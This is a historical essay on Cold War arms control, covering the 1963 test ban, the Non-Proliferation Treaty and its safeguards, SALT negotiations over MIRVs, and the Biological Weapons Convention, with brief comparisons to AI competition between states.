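The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says the negotiations took 12 days. Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* says 10, which fits the dates better, because the American and British envoys first met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and had an agreed text on 25 July. But the three governments had been discussing a test ban, on and off, since 31 October 1958.

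| From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First Soviet proposal, May 1955 | Signature, 5 August 1963 | About 8 years 3 months |
| Geneva talks open, 31 October 1958 | Signature | 4 years 9 months |
| Geneva talks open | Entry into force, 10 October 1963 | 4 years 11 months |
| First American offer of an atmospheric ban, 13 April 1959 | Agreed text, 25 July 1963 | 4 years 3 months |
| Moscow talks open, 15 July 1963 | Agreed text | 10 days |
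| Signature | Entry into force | 66 days |

The ten days of drafting in Moscow are less impressive given that the United States had been offering a partial ban for more than four years. In April 1959, President Eisenhower proposed banning tests in the atmosphere up to a height of 50 kilometres and leaving the rest for later. Khrushchev refused because he wanted a ban on all tests. The United States proposed a partial ban again in 1961 and 1962.

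### Earthquakes and inspectors

Underground testing held up the Geneva talks. In the summer of 1958 scientists from both blocs had met to work out how to detect violations of a test ban. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). But a small underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. Sometimes only an on-site inspection could tell them apart, and the scientists had not settled who would decide when to send inspectors.

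The number of visits needed depended on how many unexplained tremors the Soviet Union had each year. In January 1959 the Americans announced that data from their latest underground tests made the problem much worse than the scientists had thought. This was wrong, because an air force office had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The work was so secret that the mistake took several years to come out. The Soviet delegates, who rightly doubted the figures, saw the announcement as a diversion.

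The two sides still came fairly close. In the spring of 1960 they agreed on the outline of a ban on all but small underground tests, which would be halted temporarily, and left the number of inspections to a summit in Paris. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit produced no agreement. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three inspections a year. American officials had lowered their demand from 20 to between 8 and 10, and President Kennedy would have considered 5 or 6 if the two sides could agree on how the inspectors would work.

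Khrushchev disliked having any inspectors at all, so the two sides may have been further apart than a difference of a few visits a year suggests. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". If he meant it, the American lead was an obstacle to verification, because the Soviet Union, as the weaker side, had more to hide.

### Would a ban freeze the American lead or end it?

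Officials in Washington disagreed about how a ban would affect the American advantage. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe advised in March 1958 that by the end of the year the United States would probably be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon, so a ban would leave it with important technical advantages. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the United States had to keep testing to stay ahead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were still arguing this in April 1963.

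The three powers stopped testing for almost three years from late 1958 while they negotiated. The United States was therefore not halting alone, but it remained exposed to a Soviet decision to resume. The Soviet Union prepared in private and resumed testing on 1 September 1961. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks, but Kennedy held off atmospheric tests until April 1962, about seven months after the Soviet resumption.

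### What changed in 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two governments close to nuclear war and gave both a reason to want an agreement. But the crisis cannot fully explain the partial test ban, because Khrushchev kept rejecting one until late the following spring. Kennedy's conciliatory speech of 10 June 1963 also helped, and the Soviet quarrel with China, which was about to test its own bomb, probably did too. Averell Harriman, the chief American envoy, believed Khrushchev wanted a treaty that would leave China isolated for refusing to sign.

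On 2 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and accepted a ban that did not cover underground tests. That removed the hardest problem from the talks, since each side could detect tests in the other environments from outside the other's territory. Carl Kaysen, a member of the American delegation, recalled telephoning Soviet geophysicists he and his colleagues knew in Moscow and getting no answer, which suggested that the talks would not need experts on underground tests.

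The US Senate consented to the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. Kennedy had won the Joint Chiefs' support by promising an aggressive programme of underground testing, and both superpowers continued to develop new warheads through such tests. The Geneva talks were meant to produce a ban on all tests. That ban was not concluded until 1996, nearly 38 years after the talks began, and is still not in force.

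### From an Irish resolution to a draft treaty

Kennedy had also hoped that a test ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he said that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have them in the 1970s. France had tested its first in February 1960, in the middle of the Geneva talks. China tested its first in October 1964, fourteen months after the treaty was signed in Moscow. Neither country signed it, and both continued testing in the atmosphere for years.

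In 1958, Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, first raised at the United Nations the idea of a separate treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. He then secured three General Assembly resolutions, in 1959, 1960 and 1961, which the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* describes. According to Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), the worry at the time was less about poor countries building bombs than about the United States passing its own to West Germany and other members of NATO. The 1961 vote was unanimous partly because the Irish wording avoided the subject of sharing weapons within alliances, according to an account in the University of Maryland Digital Archive. Disagreement over such sharing then held up the treaty for another five years.

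| Counting from | To signature, 1 July 1968 | To entry into force, 5 March 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| First Irish proposal, October 1958 | 9 years 8 months | 11 years 4 months |
| Unanimous resolution, December 1961 | 6 years 6 months | 8 years 3 months |
| First American draft, 17 August 1965 | 2 years 10 months | 4 years 6 months |
| Private US–Soviet talks, September 1966 | 1 year 9 months | 3 years 5 months |
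| Matching US and Soviet drafts, 24 August 1967 | 10 months | 2 years 6 months |

All these lengths are in completed months. The 1965 draft is a reasonable starting point for measuring negotiation time, although the United States and the Soviet Union were then still proposing rival texts. Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, starts from September 1966. Timerbaev, one of the Soviet negotiators, thinks serious talks became possible only once both powers saw that they wanted the same thing.

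### A German finger on the trigger

In the early 1960s the United States promoted a Multilateral Force, a nuclear-armed fleet that several NATO allies would run together. Kennedy's advisers meant it to satisfy West Germany without giving the Germans a bomb. The Soviet government thought the fleet would give them one, and would accept no non-proliferation treaty that allowed it. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) argues that Washington could not make progress on a treaty until it decided to drop the fleet, which was becoming a dead issue by August 1965.

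Dropping the fleet was easier than agreeing on treaty language to rule it out. In the autumn of 1966 Soviet and American negotiators drafted an article forbidding the transfer of weapons to military alliances. President Johnson rejected it at Camp David because he did not want to humiliate the Germans or split NATO. The two delegations kept trying different wordings at the Waldorf-Astoria hotel in New York, and in December they settled on a promise not to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". The phrase covered alliances without mentioning them, and the two central articles reached the final treaty unchanged.

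The United States then told its allies that it thought the articles still allowed it to station nuclear weapons in Europe under American control and to discuss nuclear plans with its allies. It also thought a future European federation could inherit the British or French arsenal. American diplomats gave the Soviet Union the same interpretation in April 1967. The Soviet Union replied that it would not be bound by it, but did not contest it when the treaty went to the Senate, so the two sides did not have to agree on one interpretation.

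### Who would inspect Europe's reactors

The treaty also needed safeguards, the inspections and accounts that let outsiders check that nuclear fuel is not going into weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna was the obvious body to run them. But West Germany, France, Italy and the Benelux countries already inspected one another through Euratom, their joint nuclear organisation, and feared that outside inspectors would steal industrial secrets. The Soviet Union called this self-inspection. Some Americans agreed, and one White House adviser warned that other regions would want a "Sovatom" or an "Arabatom".

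According to a State Department history of the talks, Euratom legally owned the nuclear material in its member countries and had four plants that even the host government could not inspect without Euratom's consent. The IAEA therefore had to reach an agreement with Euratom itself.

*The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), an American briefing paper, attributed West Germany's technical objections to its reluctance to give up the bomb permanently while the Soviet Union still blocked German reunification. In March 1967, West Germany rejected a compromise that would have given Euratom three years to reach an agreement with the IAEA, after which the IAEA's own safeguards would have applied automatically.

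The idea that resolved the safeguards dispute came from within the Soviet delegation. Timerbaev writes that his colleague M. V. Antyasov pointed to a new treaty for a nuclear-free zone in Latin America, which let its members accept IAEA safeguards through either bilateral or multilateral agreements. According to the American negotiator George Bunn, Timerbaev soon proposed this approach to the Americans on an excursion in the mountains above Lake Geneva. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would require only that states conclude agreements with the IAEA, "either individually or together with other states". Euratom's members could then negotiate as a group, and the division of work between the two inspectorates could be settled later. Agreement still took months. On 24 August 1967 the superpowers presented identical drafts with the safeguards article left blank, and they filled it in only on 18 January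 1968.

### What the other states got

The states without nuclear weapons used the delay to seek changes to the treaty. A month before the full draft appeared, a Soviet diplomat complained that they were ganging up on both superpowers and that only a month or two remained to reach agreement. The August draft had no article on disarmament, so Mexico proposed one. It became Article VI, under which the parties promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* also credits Mexico with the first draft of an article recognising nuclear-free zones. Other articles promised access to civilian nuclear technology and to any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which the United States still thought might be useful for projects such as digging canals.

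Italy and West Germany obtained a time limit on the treaty. The United States had wanted it to last indefinitely but accepted 25 years, with an option to extend. A conference every five years would review how the treaty was working.

The superpowers conceded little about their own weapons. Article VI has no dates or numbers. India wanted a freeze on their arsenals and firm guarantees against nuclear attack, and got neither. The United States was willing to promise not to use nuclear weapons against most states that gave them up, but the Soviet Union would not join, because the promise would have protected West Germany while American bombs were stationed there.

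### A lead that five states shared

The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not limit the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. It preserved the advantage of states that already had the bomb over those that did not. The treaty counts as a nuclear power any state that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. This includes France and China, although both first tested after Ireland's first proposal. Had the treaty been ready in 1959, it would have recognized three nuclear powers instead of five.

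The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an awkward precedent for a single leader hoping to trade away a temporary lead, because the two strongest powers, though rivals, were on the same side in the negotiations. Each mainly gave up the freedom to supply its allies with nuclear weapons. Even so, the two needed almost two years of private talks.

The treaty counts against the view, put forward in China Books Review's commentary on AI, that a state that is behind will hold out for parity. More than 50 other states signed on the first day, and they and most later members accepted a permanently inferior position. Many gave up little because they had no prospect of building a bomb, so countries that could have built one are better evidence. Australian atomic officials were confident that they could make a weapon at short notice, and their prime minister objected to giving up the option for 25 years. Australia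 still signed in 1970 and, after a change of government, ratified in 1973. West Germany signed once Willy Brandt became chancellor in 1969. American protection made it easier for both countries to go without nuclear weapons.

India had no such protection, and it bordered China. When Canada warned Indira Gandhi that India could lose aid and nuclear cooperation if it refused to sign, she replied that she had to keep her options open. India tested a device in 1974. Pakistan would not sign without India, Israel did not sign either, and all three countries now have nuclear weapons.

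In the mid-1960s, American intelligence warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to want the bomb. In 2008, the National Security Archive counted five that had developed one since the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed, and South Africa had given its up. It is hard to say how much the treaty did to limit the spread. The political scientist Etel Solingen gives it some credit but thinks governments' need for political survival at home may have mattered more.

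### Safeguards agreements: the treaty after the treaty

After the treaty entered into force in March 1970, each state without nuclear weapons still had to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA before inspections under the treaty could begin. The original parties had to start talks within 180 days and bring an agreement into force within 18 months after that, so their deadline was about the beginning of March 1972. The IAEA already had a safeguards system, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces, but it was developed for particular plants and shipments. The treaty required safeguards on all the nuclear material in a country, so the agency first had to write a new model agreement.

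Many states missed the deadline by years. The agreement between the IAEA and Euratom's members without nuclear weapons entered into force in February 1977, almost seven years after the treaty. This delay mattered most because the agreement covered some of the world's largest nuclear industries, although Euratom's own inspectors worked throughout. Afghanistan's agreement dates from 1978 and Angola's from 2010, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Membership, Safeguards Agreements, and Additional Protocols* (2021). Some of the states with late agreements also joined the treaty late.

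Somalia ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, but the IAEA lists its safeguards agreement as in force only from 10 April 2026, some 56 years later. Somalia has no enrichment plant, plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so there was little for an inspector to see. Forecasters who use these agreements as a reference class would therefore exaggerate the danger from delay if they averaged across all parties.

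The United States had refused to wait for inspections under the Baruch Plan and again in Geneva. This time it could wait because it was not giving up any of its own weapons.

The agreements also had a large gap, because they were designed mainly to check the material that a government declared, and a government building a bomb in secret would not declare its material. In the late 1990s the IAEA introduced an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each state has to accept it separately. By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had the protocol, according to the IAEA (2025). The agency needs both to give credible assurance that a country has no undeclared nuclear material. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that the agency has drawn that broader conclusion for 75 states, with 63 more still under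 evaluation.

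## SALT and the multiple-warhead missile, 1967 to 1979

On 1 July 1968, at the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, President Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would hold talks on limiting their long-range missiles and missile defences. These became the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT. Less than seven weeks later the United States flew its first MIRV, a missile that carries several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. The Soviet Union had nothing like it, so American negotiators had a lead they could have traded. The White House kept it out of the negotiations for the next four years.

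| Date | The talks | The MIRV |
|---|---|---|
| January 1965 | | Johnson authorises the American programme |
| 21 January 1967 | Johnson writes to the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, proposing talks | |
| 16 August 1968 | | First American flight test |
| 20 August 1968 | Invasion of Czechoslovakia stops the talks from opening | |
| 17 November 1969 | Preliminary talks open in Helsinki | |
| April 1970 | Main talks open in Vienna | |
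| Summer 1970 | | United States completes its tests; first missiles enter service that year |
| 26 May 1972 | Nixon and Brezhnev sign the SALT I agreements | |
| November 1972 | SALT II opens | |
| Summer 1973 | | First Soviet flight tests |
| 1974 | Vladivostok accord, November | First Soviet missiles enter service |
| 3 October 1977 | Interim Agreement expires | |
| 18 June 1979 | Carter and Brezhnev sign SALT II | |

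### Getting to the table

The United States suggested a freeze on strategic missiles in January 1964. The Soviet Union refused because a freeze would have made its inferiority permanent, according to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016), a history based on American archives. Kosygin accepted Johnson's proposal of January 1967 in principle within five weeks. But at their meeting that summer in Glassboro, New Jersey, Kosygin changed the subject or stonewalled whenever Johnson brought up missiles. He had no authority to bargain, and the Soviet leaders wanted to reach parity before they negotiated. The United States had 1,054 launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and American officials expected the Soviet Union to have no more than about 550 by the middle of 1968. In this case the trailing state did hold out until it had nearly caught up,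 and China can be expected to do the same over AI, according to China Books Review.

Kosygin was ready for talks by June 1968, but Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia before they began. Johnson still hoped for a summit before he left office, but Richard Nixon, who won the election that November, told Moscow that he would not be bound by anything Johnson agreed. Clark Clifford, the outgoing defence secretary, warned that the United States could take a year to get back to where it was, and it took almost exactly that long. The Soviet foreign ministry offered talks on the day Nixon took office, but Nixon ordered a long review and tried to make the talks depend on Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War.

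| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First American freeze proposal to signature of SALT I | 8 years 4 months |
| Johnson's letter to signature | 5 years 4 months |
| Opening in Helsinki to signature | 2 years 6 months |
| First American MIRV test to first Soviet test | About 5 years |
| First American MIRV in service to first Soviet one | About 4 years |

So the Soviet Union needed about as long to match the MIRV as the two governments needed to get from Johnson's letter to a signature. The lead comfortably outlasted the formal talks. When Nixon and Brezhnev signed, the first Soviet test was still a year away. (The sources disagree slightly about Soviet deployment. FAS's *The Origin of MIRV*, from the Federation of American Scientists, dates it to 1975. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, gives 1974 and, from Soviet papers now in an American archive, counts ten such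 missiles that year.)

### A treaty on defences and a freeze on launchers

SALT I produced two agreements. One, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited missile defences. The Soviet Union had begun building a defence around Moscow, and the United States was planning one too. If either side could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would have a reason to build more of them. The treaty therefore allowed each country only two defended sites, one around its capital and one at a missile field, with at most 200 interceptors between them. It had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice. The United States left in 2002 (Congressional Research Service, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, 2025).

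The Interim Agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes on submarines, for five years to give the two sides time to negotiate something fuller. The Soviet Union had more of both. FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives 1,618 Soviet ICBM launchers, including those under construction, against 1,054 American ones. The Soviet Union could have up to 950 submarine launchers and the United States up to 710, provided each retired older missiles to make room. The agreement did not cover bombers or mobile missiles, and it did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry.

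Launchers, like battleships in 1921, were easy to verify. Satellites could count silos, so neither side needed to send inspectors, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone.

The omission suited Washington. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of American notes from the month of the signing, argues that the agreement "interrupts the momentum of Soviet programs" without restricting MIRVs. The United States had no new silos under construction for the freeze to stop. In June, Alexander Haig, deputy to Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wrote to Ronald Reagan that American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads under the agreement, against 3,700 Soviet ones. Those figures would hold only until the Soviet Union also had MIRVs.

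The two governments could have had a treaty on defences sooner. In 1970 the Soviet side offered to conclude one separately, but Kissinger refused because he wanted to keep leverage over Soviet offensive missiles. The deadlock lasted until 20 May 1971, when both governments announced that they would complete an ABM treaty along with some limits on offensive weapons. Kissinger got the freeze on offensive missiles that he wanted, but FAS estimates that the Soviet Union went from around 1,000 ICBMs to around 1,500 during the talks, so the freeze was set at a much higher level than the Soviet force of 1969.

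The Interim Agreement took effect quickly, in October 1972, just over four months after it was signed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, it was an executive agreement and so did not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

### Why the White House wanted to keep its MIRVs

Congress was reluctant to fund new missiles, but MIRVs let the United States double or triple its warheads without building new silos. They could also overwhelm a missile defence. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, later called them "the only feasible option" for answering the Soviet buildup when Congress was hostile to military spending. *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016), by the arms control specialist Michael Krepon, puts that buildup at 200 to 300 new missiles a year during SALT I. Krepon writes that the United States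 also wanted to be able to target Soviet missiles in their silos. Nixon also missed the superiority the United States had held during the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1969 he and Kissinger discussed MIRVs as the one issue on which "we really want to hold the line".

Many Americans wanted to give up multiple-warhead missiles. In April 1969, Senator Edward Brooke urged Nixon to propose a moratorium on testing them. Kissinger advised against it because it would limit the president's options. That summer, the House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments held hearings on resolutions for a joint moratorium, which 113 members of the House had sponsored or cosponsored.

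Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the SALT delegation, proposed that both sides stop where they were, with no MIRVs and no missile defences. The case for this rested partly on American self-interest, because Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and could eventually carry more warheads. If the Soviet Union put eight warheads on each of 400 SS-9s, its biggest missiles, it would have 3,200 to fire at about a thousand American silos. Two of Kissinger's staff were persuaded, as was Laird for a few months, but Nixon forbade Smith to put the plan to the Soviet delegation.

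Smith was not allowed even to raise the subject of MIRVs in Helsinki that winter, and the Soviet delegates did not raise it either. He thought the Soviets might have been waiting for Congress to force the Americans to bring it up.

### The offers of April 1970

Congress kept up the pressure, so the White House needed a position. In March, *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* called for four options for the Vienna talks, one of which banned MIRVs. The following month, each side proposed its own ban.

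| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

Each side proposed terms that would have favored it. The Americans had nearly finished testing MIRVs, and under their proposal they could have built and stored them, while the Soviet Union could never have tested one. Under the Soviet proposal, Soviet engineers could have kept testing until they caught up, and the Americans would have had to stop production with no good way to check whether the Soviet Union was building MIRVs in secret.

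Kissinger had added the demand for inspections expecting Moscow to refuse it, according to Kieninger. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation, said in an interview published by the National Security Archive that inspection "was not essential to our position" and that the Americans did not even know how they would carry it out. The Americans also wanted limits on Soviet air-defence missiles and the dismantling of early-warning radars, according to Krepon's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). The same essay quotes Kissinger's memoirs, where he wrote that the proposal's advantage was to give the administration "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations". Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, remembered Kissinger teasing him about how clever it was to suggest banning something that only the Americans had.

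### Could a ban have been agreed in 1969 or 1970?

A MIRV ban would have depended on stopping flight tests, because radar and satellites could detect a test but could not tell a finished MIRV missile from an ordinary one. A committee of outside advisers under John McCloy told Nixon that the United States could monitor such a ban without inspections on Soviet territory. But a test ban would have treated both sides equally only if neither had finished testing. The United States had flight-tested MIRVs on its Minuteman missile seven times by June 1969 and planned 21 more tests over the next year. It completed the test programme in the summer of 1970, a few months after the main talks began.

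There was therefore very little time to agree on a ban. Garthoff thought one was "barely possible" when SALT opened, very difficult by 1970, and virtually impossible afterwards. Once the Americans had tested a MIRV, they could deploy it as soon as any ban broke down, while the Soviet Union would have had to start from the beginning. Garthoff attributes much of the problem to the year lost after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, although Nixon's policy review took up part of that year. Brooke's moratorium might have saved some time, since the two leaders could have announced it without waiting for a treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that it would mean trusting "an unpredictable adversary" without the protections of a treaty.

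Nobody knows how Moscow would have responded to a proposed MIRV ban. Garthoff later talked to former Soviet negotiators and became convinced that their leaders had not yet decided. Podvig's evidence is consistent with that. Between the late 1960s and the early 1970s, Soviet generals, designers and politicians argued bitterly over the future of their missiles, in a dispute known as the "small civil war". The side that won wanted MIRVs in hardened silos. But work on the first of the new missiles began in 1969, and on two others in 1970, so a ban would have required Brezhnev to stop projects that already had powerful backers.

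American officials who favoured a MIRV ban were not confident of getting one. In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memorandum written the month before the Vienna talks, Spiers (1970) argued that a ban would serve American security best and wanted the delegation to find out whether it was feasible. William Hyland, a close associate of Kissinger, later called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I, but doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced both a MIRV ban and a tight limit on defences through the Pentagon and then sold the package to the Soviet Union.

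When the Soviet delegation renewed its offer in Helsinki in November 1970, the McCloy committee proposed adding a ban on flight tests to it. In a paper published by the National Security Archive, the committee pointed out that the United States had never offered a test ban without on-site inspection. The proposal probably came too late, because by then only the Soviet Union still needed to test.

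A ban on multiple-warhead missiles was possible in 1969 but probably unlikely. It would have needed an American president who wanted it from his first weeks in office and a Soviet leadership willing to stop a programme just as it was starting. There was no such president, so nobody found out whether the Soviet leadership would have agreed. A shorter negotiation would not have helped if the United States had still wanted to keep the weapon.

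### What Kissinger regretted

In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had given more thought in 1969 and 1970 to what "a MIRVed world" would mean. Five years later he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that both countries would have been better off if they could have avoided developing MIRVs.

Krepon does not believe that Kissinger had failed to think it through. In July 1970 Kissinger sent Nixon a memorandum explaining that American silos would become vulnerable once the Soviet Union had MIRVs too. According to the source notes in the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*, Kissinger's aide Winston Lord found one forecast that month so gloomy that it raised the question of why the United States should want an agreement. Nixon read it and called it a very thoughtful paper.

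The White House did misjudge how soon the Soviet Union would deploy MIRVs. In 1969 Smith's agency expected the Soviet Union to be able to put eight warheads on its largest missiles by 1978, but the successor to the SS-9 entered service with eight in 1974. According to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*, American officials thought the Russians were still five years from developing MIRVs when the Soviet Union tested them in 1973. Officials had also expected the Soviet Union to take longer to build the atomic bomb. Kissinger had told senators in June 1972 that the United States would keep its lead in warheads for the life of the Interim Agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. He was right about the total number of strategic warheads, but the Soviet Union caught up on land-based missiles around the middle of the decade.

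### SALT II: asking for limits after the lead had shrunk

The SALT II talks opened in November 1972 to negotiate a permanent treaty to replace the Interim Agreement. By March 1973 Kissinger was warning the new head of the American delegation that unlimited Soviet MIRVs would create "an unbelievable strategic problem". In another document published by the State Department, he told Nixon that whether to limit MIRVs was the "central and most difficult issue" in the talks.

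In May 1973 Kissinger went to Brezhnev's hunting lodge at Zavidovo and proposed that the Soviet Union not test MIRVs on its land-based missiles until the Interim Agreement expired, while the United States would keep the MIRVs it already had. Brezhnev refused outright, and the Soviet tests began that summer. In August Kissinger admitted privately that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

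Kissinger tried again in March 1974, offering to let the Soviet Union keep more missiles in total if the United States could have more with MIRVs. Brezhnev insisted on equal numbers of MIRVs. At the end of that month, Kissinger spoke by telephone with James Schlesinger, by then defence secretary, and one of them conceded that the administration had "nothing left to offer the Soviets". In private, Kissinger considered giving up the B-1 bomber or the Trident submarine in exchange for Soviet restraint.

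While only the United States had MIRVs, the White House saw a ban as a concession with nothing in return, so it would not negotiate seriously. It became eager for limits once it could see that its lead was ending. By then the Soviet Union could expect to have MIRVs soon without conceding anything, so the American lead was worth much less as a bargaining counter than it would have been in 1969. The same could happen to anyone with a technological lead who puts off bargaining until they are worried about rivals catching up.

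In November 1974, Brezhnev met Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, at Vladivostok and dropped a long-standing demand for compensation for American aircraft based in Europe, perhaps to help Ford against critics at home. They agreed that each side could have 2,400 missiles and bombers, including up to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs. But the limit on MIRVs was very high, given that by Podvig's count the Soviet Union then had ten such missiles. David Aaron, later President Carter's deputy national security adviser, says in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with David Aaron, 1986* (1986) that Democrats thought the two governments had stapled their existing defence plans together.

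Turning the Vladivostok accord into a treaty took another four and a half years. The two sides disagreed over whether the Soviet Backfire bomber counted as a strategic weapon and how to count American cruise missiles. Ford did not push for a treaty before the 1976 election. In March 1977, Carter proposed much deeper cuts, including a limit of 1,200 missiles with MIRVs, but the Soviet Union rejected them. Paul Warnke, Carter's chief negotiator, said in an interview published by WGBH that the final text gave Brezhnev "the cosmetics of Vladivostok" while getting close to Carter's numbers. The treaty kept the ceiling of 1,320 but extended it to bombers with long-range cruise missiles, and it limited missiles with MIRVs to 1,200. The overall ceiling was to fall from 2,400 to 2,250 at the start of 1981.

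Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty on 18 June 1979, more than six and a half years after the talks opened. The treaty limited each ICBM to ten warheads. At Senate hearings that summer, critics objected that it preserved the Soviet advantage in large missiles. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, and the Senate never approved the treaty.

Those critics believed that accurate Soviet MIRVs would soon be able to destroy nearly all the American missiles in their silos. Podvig's research suggests that they were much too alarmed. Soviet test records show that the missiles of the late 1970s missed by about 400 metres, whereas American intelligence estimated 220 to 280. Podvig estimates that in 1991 the Soviet force barely had the capability that American analysts credited it with in 1981. American submarines and bombers would have survived an attack on the silos in any case.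 Losing the MIRV lead still did the United States considerable harm, because fear of the Soviet missiles helped to defeat SALT II and to justify an expensive new American buildup.

### Keeping to an agreement that had expired

The Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977, twenty months before a new treaty was ready to sign, and neither government was legally bound by it after that. Both announced that they would still do nothing incompatible with its terms, according to *Brief History of Arms Control Agreements*, a course page from the University of California, San Diego.

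The Soviet record on silos matches the promise. In Podvig's published figures, which leave out the oldest types, the number of Soviet ICBMs stayed at 1,416 from 1976 to 1979 and then dropped to 1,398. But the number of Soviet land-based MIRVs grew, and multiplying Podvig's missile counts by the warheads each type carried gives that growth.

| Year | Soviet ICBMs with MIRVs | Warheads on them |
|---|---|---|
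| 1974 | 10 | 80 |
| 1975 | 86 | 528 |
| 1976 | 204 | 1,268 |
| 1977 | 332 | 2,072 |

By 1978–79 the Soviet Union had almost 500 of these missiles, with more than 3,000 warheads. It could add about 500 warheads a year without exceeding the launcher limit, so it gave up little by continuing to observe it. The Congressional Research Service likewise says that Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned forces. Even so, the Soviet Union had been adding some 200 ICBMs a year before the freeze, and both sides could check by satellite that the other had not resumed its buildup. The United States and Russia did not agree to remove MIRVs from land-based missiles until June 1992, and START II, the January 1993 treaty that codified that agreement, never entered into force.

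## The biological and chemical weapons conventions: three years and a quarter of a century

Diplomats had long treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of both in war but not their manufacture. In August 1968 the disarmament conference in Geneva put chemical weapons on its agenda, and Britain proposed separating the two and dealing with biological weapons first. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature less than four years later, with no provision for inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspectors into factories and arsenals, took more than 24 years to open for signature.

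### Germs first

*UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*, a catalogue of documents by CBW Events, dates the British working paper to 6 August 1968. Britain followed it with a draft treaty on 10 July 1969. Most delegations received the draft coldly, according to Rissanen's *The Biological Weapons Convention*. In September the Soviet Union countered with a draft that covered both biological and chemical weapons, and warned that a separate biological treaty might speed up the chemical arms race.

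According to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, the United States backed Britain for practical reasons. Armies had used gas in modern wars, and many states kept stocks of it to deter or answer an attack. They would be reluctant to give up their stocks without reliable assurance that other states would do the same. Biological weapons looked easier to ban, so a ban on them did not need to wait for one on chemical weapons.

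On 25 November 1969 President Nixon unconditionally renounced biological weapons and ordered a plan for disposing of American stocks, so the United States could no longer use its biological arsenal as a bargaining counter. Other delegations became more favourable to the British approach, but the Soviet Union resisted it until 30 March 1971, when it abruptly introduced its own draft of a biological treaty. The superpowers submitted identical drafts on 5 August. The Geneva committee finished its work on 28 September, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972, two years and nine months after the British draft and just over a year after the Soviet change of mind.

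Leaving out verification made the biological convention much easier to negotiate. The British draft had included a way to investigate complaints, but the Soviet Union would support a biological treaty only without inspections. The final text requires parties to consult one another and lets them complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Britain refused to sponsor the joint draft, according to a newspaper headline in the CBW Events catalogue, and France abstained in the General Assembly partly because it thought the controls inadequate. But Kenyon writes in *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century* that people then commonly believed a biological ban could be satisfactory without elaborate verification, and that this belief has since gone out of favour.

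Ratification took slightly longer than the talks. The convention needed 22 ratifications, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The US Senate's foreign relations committee held it back for more than two years, waiting for a separate dispute about tear gas and herbicides under the Geneva Protocol to be settled. The convention entered into force on 26 March 1975.

### The secret Soviet programme

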